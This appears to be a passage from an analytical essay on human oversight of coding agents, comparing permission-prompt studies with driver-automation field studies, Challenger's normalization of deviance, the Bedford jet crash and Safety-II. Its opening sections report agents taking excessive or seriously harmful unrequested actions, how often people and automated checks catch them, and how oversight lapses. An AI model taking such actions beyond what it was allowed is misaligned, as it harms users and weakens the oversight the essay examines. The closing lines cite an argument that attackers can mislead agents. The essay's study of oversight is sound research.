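Even so, people did not always stick to their stated limits. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask me" over "always" or "never", and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Almost half of this group (17 of 35) approved at least one action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. The group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, but felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan had added people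 to this group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a hazard. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, which makes the misses hard to excuse, but a test with only clear cases cannot show how well people judge doubtful ones, where experienced users may have their greatest advantage.

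### Harm in real sessions

The earlier comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions avoids the artificial setting but has no planted hazard. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. The check was still optional at the time, so people who chose it may have differed from the others in their caution or in their work. The flagging could also have distorted the comparison, as the earlier example showed. The grader, like the check, was an AI model and might overlook the same kinds of harm.

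Even without these problems, the comparison would not show how attentive the manual users were. The rate of harm was 2.6 times as high with manual approval, so if agents attempted equally many seriously harmful actions in both kinds of session, users missed 2.6 times as many as the check did. If the check caught 89% of these actions, as in the experiment, users caught about 71%. If real cases were harder and the check caught only 65%, users caught about 8%.

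### Approving and watching

The experiment supports the February article's conclusion that making people approve every action may add friction without much safety, but for a different reason. In the experiment, people paid little attention to the prompts. The article's reason was that experienced users had found another effective way to oversee the agent, and the experiment did not test that.

Research on automation gives some reason to doubt that watching works better. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that people monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. A developer who answers email while an agent runs is in this situation. The review counts against assuming that experience makes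 people good at watching, though it does not show that watching is worse than approving.

People can also actively oversee an agent without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose code contained defects that caused no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their detection rate varied considerably between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. Counting interruptions likewise doesn't measure whether people checked the right thing.

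Whether weak approval is worth requiring depends on what would replace it. With the earlier figures (8 cents per check, one hazard in 10,000 actions and a $100,000 loss), approving each action at a detection rate of 13.6% is worth $1.36 to everyone together, or 17 times its cost. Even at 5%, it is worth 50 cents. But if the automated check already reviews every action, people's approval adds only 6 catches in 1,053, which is worth about 6 cents, slightly less than it costs. With so few cases, the true value could easily be between 2 and 12 cents.

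Given these figures, a regulator could reasonably drop per-action approval for tools with a good automated check and keep it for tools with none. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People might pay more attention to a few important prompts than to a hundred routine ones, but the August experiment did not test this either.

To test the February argument directly, researchers would randomly assign experienced developers, working on projects they care about, either to approve each of the agent's actions or to watch the agent. They would plant the same harmless imitation of a dangerous action in both groups and count only the developers who stopped it before a real one would have done damage. With about 200 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 14% of one group and 25% of the other stopped the action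 in time. Anthropic's August experiment had more than twice as many people.

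## Field studies of drivers using partial automation

For about a decade, drivers have been overseeing cars with partial automation. These cars combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows to keep a distance from the car ahead, with lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). The driver's task is monitor-and-intervene, which means watching the road and taking over whenever the system gets something wrong.

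Researchers can put cameras in partially automated cars and film the same drivers for weeks, with the system on and off. This lets them see whether a driver's behavior has changed, which they cannot learn by comparing new users with experienced ones.

### A month with a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, ran the best-known of these studies with a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally described 20 volunteers who each drove a borrowed car for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only, and ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering. After a month, the Pilot Assist drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such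 as handling a phone, as at the start.

IIHS later found mistakes in how analysts had coded the Volvo video. It recoded all the Volvo footage and set the Evoque data aside. In the corrected data, the ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups of Volvo drivers to the original ten. Analysts coded every second of highway driving above 25 mph for activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming and using a phone.

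| Share of driving time spent on such activities | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (the original 10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B look like textbook cases of complacency. At first they were more careful with Pilot Assist on than off, but within a month this had reversed. The difference-in-differences method, which Awan used on code reviews, gives a rough estimate of the change. Group A's distraction rose by 13.1 percentage points with Pilot Assist and by 4.7 points without it, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was 20.5 points for group B and −1.6 points for group C.

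However, these two groups hardly used the system. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten drivers in group A drove with Pilot Assist for a total of about an hour, and those in group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7% therefore amounts to roughly nine minutes of distraction. In group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in the second half of the month as in the first, but the margin of error ran from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise. The figure of 17 for hands off the wheel also needs care, because in the later paper a ratio of 17 compares driving with and without Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, while the rise since weeks 1 and 2 is about tenfold. Drivers in group B almost never took both hands off the wheel.

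Following the same people does not remove selection entirely either, because drivers choose when to turn the system on. Reagan and colleagues think that some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist and then gave it up. Suppose five drivers are never distracted while using it and five are distracted 20% of the time. If all ten use it equally, the group is distracted for 10% of the time the system is on. If the five careful drivers stop using it, that figure doubles to 20%, even though no driver has become more distracted while using it.

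The nine drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, roughly twice as much as without it, and this share did not drift. The evidence on them is also much stronger, since they used the system for about 26 hours, compared with less than 6 for the other two groups combined.

It is hard to say why group C was different. Its members drove more than twice as many highway hours as either other group. Volvo had also updated the software, so lane centering cut out less often. In training, groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, from Volvo's material, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it before trying it themselves. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system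 works well may relax sooner. If so, group C resembles the heavy users of coding agents whose habits Anthropic wants regulators to learn from. But if the training made the difference, group C's habits partly reflect what a researcher told them, and are poor evidence of how much drivers need to watch the car.

### Getting used to the car

People may also become more distracted because they are getting used to a new car. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues trained 30 people with no experience of automation and filmed their commutes for six to eight weeks. The drivers did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but the rise did not depend on whether the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues therefore doubt that reliance on the automation caused it. Distraction also rose in the Volvo study, where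 group C's odds of being distracted without any automation increased by about half over the month.

Other results from the 30 commuters do suggest that the automation had an effect. The car's warnings became more frequent, and drivers reported feeling more comfortable not watching closely. When they were new to the automation, they seemed to pay more attention with it than without it, based on a test of their reactions to signals during highway driving. Six weeks later, their attention with automation had fallen, but only on the easier stretch of road. They also used the automation less where driving was more demanding. This pattern could be skilled adaptation, since a skilled driver would relax only on easy roads, but the study did not test whether drivers still noticed hazards there.

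*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) extends the evidence beyond a few weeks by comparing car owners with borrowers. It uses video from two Virginia Tech Transportation Institute studies. One followed people in their own cars for a year, and the other lent cars to 120 people for four weeks each. The figures below give the share of sampled video clips in which the driver was doing something besides driving.

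| | Steering and speed automation on | Automation off |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 58% | 47% |
| Borrowers | 60% | 69% |

Owners were more distracted with the automation on, while borrowers were more distracted with it off. DBusiness linked the owners' behaviour to their greater familiarity with the technology. Dunn and colleagues similarly propose that drivers first test the system in a "novelty" phase, then start to trust it, and may come to rely on it too much.

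The figures support this less well than they seem to. Owners and borrowers were distracted about equally often with the automation on. Borrowers were distracted far more often than owners with it off, and learning to trust the automation does not obviously explain that difference. The two studies also sampled their clips differently. For owners, researchers matched each clip with the automation on to one with it off from the same driver, at a similar speed and time of day, but they did not do this for borrowers.

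Dunn and colleagues list further differences that could produce the gap. The borrowers received detailed training, which car dealers rarely give buyers. Owners may also turn the automation on because they already plan to do something else, rather than becoming distracted because it is on. The owners had also chosen these cars and then volunteered for the study, which could have affected the results. However, one comparison among the owners suggests learning. With the automation on, owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing something that took their eyes or hands off driving. When Dunn and colleagues left out five people who had owned their cars for less than three months, the ratio rose to 2.

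A better test would compare the same owners in their first and twelfth months. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a study that could do this. The study, by the research charity that sponsored Dunn's work, has data on more than 230 drivers, some for as long as 18 months. It will also examine whether people switch the automation on when they plan to do something distracting. It will not show how all other drivers behave. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) notes that most research on drivers' experience with these systems has focused on owners of new cars, although most cars sold in the United States are used.

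### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Drivers' attention wanders, so cars with partial automation check for signs of inattention and issue warnings. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports how 14 people responded to these warnings during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles.

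If a driver did not respond to a reminder in time, the car escalated to more insistent alarms and eventually locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to one person. Between the first and fourth weeks, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%. Someone who saw only this figure would conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

But initial reminders became 26% more frequent, and the video showed that in the seconds around them, drivers spent more time looking away, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel. They had learned to respond quickly enough to prevent an escalation and then go back to what they were doing. Part of this was reasonable, because about half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. But drivers could give the response the car measured without watching the road. Users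 can likewise click on a coding agent's permission prompt without checking the action they are approving.

### Whether less attention is safe

People who eat or use their phones while the car steers are acting as if the system makes this safe enough, and they could be right. Dunn and colleagues note that if drivers will do other things anyway, the best time is probably when the car is helping. They also cite early results from an MIT study in which Tesla drivers stayed alert enough to deal with tricky situations. Among the owners, the rate of crashes and near-crashes did not differ significantly between driving with the automation on and driving with it off.

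According to a 2006 study that Dunn and colleagues cite, drivers who look away from the road for more than two seconds in total double their risk of a crash or near-crash. In weeks 3 and 4, group C was distracted 33.7% of the time with Pilot Assist and 18.7% without it. If any distraction doubles the risk, with or without Pilot Assist, distraction would make the average risk 1.337/1.187, or 1.13 times, as high with the system. By this rough calculation, the system would have to prevent about 11% of crashes to make up for the added distraction.

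The drivers' bet is therefore not absurd on average, but it could still be a bad one if distraction matters most in situations the system can't handle. Reagan and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which drivers using partial automation took up other tasks and then did not recover when the system unexpectedly failed, even though researchers had told them to stay alert for a failure.

Crash records should show which effect is larger, but they are hard to interpret. IIHS (2024) reported on two studies of BMW and Nissan cars. One, by its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control and lane centering brought no further benefit. BMWs with adaptive cruise control had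 fewer such claims, but lane centering again added no clear benefit.

Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so thousands of minor collisions in town could have hidden a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied police reports from 17 states, which do record it. The initial results favored partial automation. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, the rate of rear-end crashes was 54% lower for Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with Nissan's partial automation. The second group's rate was about 17% lower than the first's (0.38/0.46 ≈ 0.83).

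Cicchino then compared fast roads with slow ones. Drivers mostly use partial automation on highways, and below 37 mph the Nissan's lane centering works only behind another vehicle. If the automation caused the benefit, the benefit should be much larger on fast roads. It was the same on both, so something else about the cars or their buyers probably caused it.

A confounder is a factor that varies along with the supposed cause and produces the effect attributed to it. Cicchino identified headlights as a likely confounder. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were also largest in the dark. The same approach could help with coding agents. If teams that let agents run unattended also had fewer failures in work where they used no agents, their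 good record with agents would be weak evidence about that way of supervising them.

The crash studies do not show that partial automation is harmful either. Neither could establish whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If drivers use it for 10% of their miles, doubling the risk during those miles would raise their total crashes by only 10%, and halving it would lower them by 5%. Better headlights or more careful owners could hide either effect. The cars were also five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better.

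For years, Tesla has published figures in which its cars travel several times as far between crashes with Autopilot on as the average American car does. The usual objection is that people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is one crash every 4 million miles on highways and one every million miles elsewhere, and that the automation has no effect on safety. If 95% of the miles driven with it on are on highways, there will be one crash every 3.5 million of those miles. The average car does only about a third of its miles on highways, so it will crash once every 1.3 million miles. Cars would then appear 2.6 times as safe with the automation on, purely because of where people use it.

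Ford's customers passed 1 billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in the fall of 2026, five years after the system's debut, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. This total shows how much people use BlueCruise, but calculating a crash rate would also require a reliable count of crashes. Ford may not have one, because its data programs do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

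### How the car shapes the habit

Drivers' habits also depend on how the car responds when they intervene. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering if the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, while Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow the adjustment and keep assisting. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of these four systems, who watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do.

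In one video, the car came up behind a pickup towing a trailer that weaved in and out of the next lane. Owners of systems that share the steering were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side. With a pickup that held steady on the lane line, the differences were 40% and 26%.

Most owners of each of the four systems thought that theirs kept working when they steered, but the GM and Tesla systems did not. The owners' beliefs about the design therefore do not explain the difference well. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time. Hands-free driving is unlikely to explain the difference, because each pair of brands includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. However, these are survey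 answers, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways that affect how they drive.

If Mueller is right, a low intervention rate partly reflects the product. The car may rarely need help, or the carmaker may have made intervening a nuisance. Similarly, developers might interrupt a coding agent less often if it loses its place each time they do. A regulator who concluded from their reluctance that the agent could be left alone would reward bad design.

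### Crashes into stopped vehicles

In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on two fatal crashes in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph without braking or swerving. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* identifies the drivers' overreliance on the automation and their distraction as factors in both crashes. The driver in the Philadelphia crash was also impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

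Oversight failed in the San Antonio crash even though a camera was tracking the driver's eyes. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. The monitoring software still rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, so a series of shorter looks did not register. The driver later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road".

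Finding that the drivers in both crashes were distracted would not prove much by itself. If drivers using these systems are distracted a third of the time, as group C was, both drivers would be distracted about one time in nine even if distraction had nothing to do with the crashes. The eye-tracking record is better evidence because it shows that the San Antonio driver was not looking at the hazard. Another driver, just ahead in the same lane, saw the stationary car and narrowly avoided it.

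Experience would probably not have taught either driver about this hazard. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, because the car might otherwise brake for road signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. A driver could watch the system slow correctly for moving traffic every day for years without discovering that it may not slow for a stopped car.

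As with a silenced alarm, the worst harm fell on others. The Ford drivers had minor injuries, and the three people who died were all in the vehicles they hit. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports similar crashes involving another company's driver-assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into that system in September over five crashes, all into stopped vehicles.

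Regulators have concentrated on getting cars to monitor their drivers better. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had on American roads, to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) suggests that inattention is still a problem. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, although the videos can't establish how common this is. NHTSA also has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires an attentive driver. One concerns poor visibility and covers 3.2 million cars. The other began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations.

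The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over time and check that a driver who faces forward is looking at the road. It also wants NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. European and IIHS test programs already set stricter standards for monitoring, but no federal standard exists. The Tesla study gives a reason to test any such standard on drivers who have used the system for a month, because the reminders seemed increasingly effective when judged by escalations alone.

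The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete, partly because manufacturers often don't learn of the crashes. Much of what manufacturers do report is hidden from the public. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deadly crashes involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further cases in November, also in redacted records.

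Even a complete list of crashes with the system "engaged" would mix drivers who failed to act with drivers who acted wrongly. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden the driver assistance. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, so the problem was the driver's intervention. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to make cars with partial automation record whether the system was on, which alerts it gave and what faults it had. Investigators could then distinguish these two kinds of failure.

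## Accident investigations and the normalization of deviance

Many aircraft already carry the kind of recorder the NTSB wants in cars. After a crash, investigators can sometimes show what the crew did on its last flight and on a hundred flights before it. They often find that people had departed from proper practice for a long time without harm, which commentators usually call normalization of deviance. Diane Vaughan developed that concept, though, from a case in which engineers had mostly followed their rules.

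### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, where a pair of rubber O-rings should have made a seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings, but their position changed as damage appeared.

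| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The top-level review before the next flight did not cover it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Acceptable: they calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
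| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Hot gas had passed a primary ring, and heat had reached its backup | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had eroded too | They blamed a weak leak test, raised the test pressure and kept flying |

The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum. It occurred in a nozzle joint rather than the type of joint that later failed on Challenger, but it should have cast doubt on the calculations for both. NASA's booster manager responded with a "launch constraint" and then waived it for all six later flights. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they had got away with it before. Commission member Richard Feynman, a physicist, compared this to Russian roulette.

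### What Vaughan found in the archives

At first Vaughan believed something similar. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls choosing Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct and picking the three most controversial rule violations to study closely. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules.

Commission members misunderstood the waivers, for example, because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before the flight, and a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk" also alarmed Feynman, but it appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts. A procedure written before the first shuttle flight required engineers to decide whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable.

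Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers treated new damage as a possible danger, analyzed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next mission returned safely, their conclusion became a precedent for accepting such damage. Managers made these decisions together with engineers, including those who later opposed the Challenger launch. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

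*System Effects*, Vaughan's later comparison with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, explains why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without any. Others seemed weak, because the circumstances looked unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that named cold as a concern reached NASA's top-level review as a single page that did not mention temperature.

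Vaughan is convincing about the waivers, but some of the commission's evidence fits the theory less well. It shows that some people still saw the danger clearly and that NASA broke at least one rule. A 1979 NASA memo called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable", and in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. NASA's booster office also didn't report the launch constraint to the next level of management, although the rules required it to.

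Accounts such as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* apply the concept to departures from safety protocols, which can obscure that NASA's engineers held the required reviews. Over time, though, they accepted more damage. A developer who answers every permission prompt could drift in the same way by approving slightly riskier commands each month, and a perfect compliance record would not show this.

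### The flights without damage

On the night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights that had suffered O-ring damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They did not look at the flights without damage.

When the commission included every flight, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 31°F.

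NASA's leak test was a possible confounder, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test's pressure, which could itself lead to erosion. But temperature still seems to matter, because among the 15 flights that the commission's table lists after that change, the joints between booster segments had damage on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warmer ones.

The managers lacked a denominator, the total number of cases in which something could have happened, whether or not it did. Accident investigators can easily make the same mistake because they start with a case that went wrong.

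### The crash at Bedford

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people on board. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the elevator, ailerons and rudder still while the plane is parked. A flight-control check, in which a pilot moves each control through its full range before takeoff, would have revealed this. The flight recorder showed that the same two pilots had skipped the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in that plane.

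The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks the pilots made before each of 176 recorded takeoffs, including the last. They made 2 complete checks and 16 partial ones, and none before about 90% of the takeoffs. They made at least a partial check before 7 of the first 10 takeoffs, but before only 1 of the 60 from the 48th to the 107th. Their last complete check was for the 14th takeoff.

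The NTSB had little direct evidence of the pilots' reasons, because both had died. It attributed their neglect of checklists to complacency that probably grew because they had flown almost exclusively with each other for years. Airline pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met, which makes it harder for a crew to develop private habits. Nobody else was likely to correct these two, because one of them was responsible for enforcing the company's procedures and a 2012 safety audit did not include watching them fly.

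Investigators could establish the mechanism and the sequence in detail. When the captain pushed the throttles forward, they stopped at about half their usual travel, but he continued the takeoff. After he first said that the lock was on, the crew still had about 11 seconds to begin stopping and stay on the pavement. They braked after about 10 seconds but took another 4 seconds to reduce power.

The plane's design also played a part. With the gust lock on, a mechanical interlock was supposed to limit the throttles to 6 degrees of movement. In tests on nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times that far. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the design from drawings, without testing whether it worked. The NTSB concluded that an interlock that worked as intended would most likely have prevented the accident.

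A skipped check can kill people if the lock is on and the interlock fails, but the crash does not show how often skipping it causes harm. These pilots had skipped the complete check more than 170 times without an accident, and nobody would have examined their recorder if the lock had also been off on the last flight.

### How common were skipped checks?

The NTSB found no data on how often other business pilots skipped the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made an incomplete check before 15.62% of the flights and no valid check before 2.03%, for a total of 17.66%.

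The Bedford crew was less ordinary than this suggests. They skipped the check entirely about 44 times as often as the average crew, and even a partial check would have exposed the gust lock, because it held all the main control surfaces at once.

There may be other crews like them that the average doesn't show. The aircraft made about 379 flights each, so nine aircraft whose crews skipped the check 90% of the time could account for all 2,923 flights without one. Those flights could equally have been spread thinly across hundreds of crews. The data were anonymous, so they don't show which happened or, as Flying points out, why crews skipped the check. They came only from operators that monitor their flight data, about 1% of business operators, and others may well be less careful.

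To judge from accident records whether skipping a check is dangerous, investigators also need to know how often crews skip it before ordinary takeoffs. Suppose crews had skipped a check before 18 of 100 accidents. If they also skip it before 18% of ordinary takeoffs, the record gives no reason to think that skipping it raises the risk. If they skip it before only 2% of ordinary takeoffs, a takeoff without the check is about 11 times as likely to end in an accident as one with it. Even then, skipping the check might not be the cause, because the pilots who skip checks might be worse pilots in other ways.

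The Bedford investigators could work out from the aircraft's design that a check would have revealed the lock, so they did not need data from other flights. A regulator deciding how much effort to spend on enforcing the check does need that data. NBAA's figures provide only part of it, because they show how often crews skipped the check but do not compare what happened on flights with and without it.

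Before the crash, crews made no check on an average of 2.80% of flights. After the NTSB's preliminary report, the average fell to 1.47%, although some of the decline may have started earlier, since the rate had peaked at 6.29% in January 2013. By the end of 2015, it had risen back to about 2%. The overall rate of incomplete and missing checks hardly changed, averaging 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it. A brief improvement after a scare is what one would expect from complacent crews, but NBAA could not tell whether the same crews had improved and then relapsed.

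### Drifting toward a boundary

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation of such drift. He pictured work as happening within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt; beyond the second, workers are overloaded; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from the second by looking for easier methods. Both pressures tend to push work toward the third.

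People notice the cost and the effort every day, but they may discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. Multiple layers of protection make it even harder to see. As long as the Bedford pilots released the gust lock, skipping the check had no visible effect. Its safety depended on their reliably releasing the lock and on an interlock whose flaw they probably didn't know about. Rasmussen therefore expected campaigns against individual violations to achieve little. He recommended making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it.

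Rasmussen's account can explain the Bedford crash, but it does not predict how fast drift will occur or where it will stop. In NBAA's data, incomplete checks did not rise steadily over three years. Perhaps business aviation had already drifted as far as it was going to, or perhaps training and professional pride counteracted the drift. Rasmussen's account is hard to test because it is compatible with all these patterns.

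Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described a related danger in the 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook traced the accident partly to "practical drift", in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure. The rules required fighters to search the area before other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had made a habit of entering before the search, which suited their missions and caused no trouble for a long time, but the fighter pilots still expected to be the first to arrive.

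Snook argues that departing from a written rule can be sensible for the group that does it and still be dangerous, because other groups rely on the rule. Similarly, on a software team, one developer might stop reading an agent's commands because the company has backups, while the person who runs the backups keeps them to a minimum because developers are supposed to read every command.

### Departures that keep work going

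The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and others object to investigators' search for departures from the rules. They call their approach Safety-II and contrast it with Safety-I, which studies mainly what goes wrong. If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, Hollnagel argues, people should also study how it succeeds the other 9,999 times. It usually succeeds because workers adjust to missing equipment, conflicting goals and instructions that don't quite fit. Without these adjustments work slows down, which is why workers can disrupt an employer without going on strike by following every rule.

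On this view, the same kinds of adjustment lead to both success and failure. Investigators find departures before an accident because departures precede almost everything, and those departures look like causes only because the investigators know an accident followed. The near-miss experiments, in which people judged identical decisions by their outcomes, give some support to this worry.

Airlines have tested part of it by observing ordinary flights. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit and confidentially records problems, mistakes and departures from procedure. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013. Crews intentionally broke a procedure at least once on 49% of them. The true share may be higher, because pilots probably behave better when observed.

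Most such departures cause no immediate trouble. Robert Helmreich, whose research group developed the audits, reported in 2000 that violations made up 54% of the errors observers had recorded, but that only 2% of the violations put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong altitude. Errors due to lack of skill made up only 5% of the total, but 69% of them had such consequences. An airline that looked only at how often errors occurred would focus on violations and neglect the errors more likely to put an aircraft in an undesirable state.

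This supports Safety-II's claim that departures are normal and usually harmless at the time, but it does not show that they are useful. The NTSB cites industry data in which errors were substantially more likely after a procedure was broken. This does not prove that violations cause errors, because difficult flights could produce both. The NTSB also reviewed ten takeoff accidents between 1978 and 1990 and found that a missing or poorly done checklist had helped cause six of them.

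Safety-II is most persuasive when following the rule would have stopped the work. The Bedford pilots could have moved the controls in well under a minute, and if the lock had been off, their flight would have gone ahead. Skipping this step does not seem to have helped them do their work. The case for adjustment is stronger for a developer who faces hundreds of prompts in a session.

### A Challenger for coding agents?

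In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in an essay. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its main argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI models take consequential actions, even though the models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when someone is deliberately trying to mislead them. Because these actions usually go well, companies relax their precautions or drop human oversight, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

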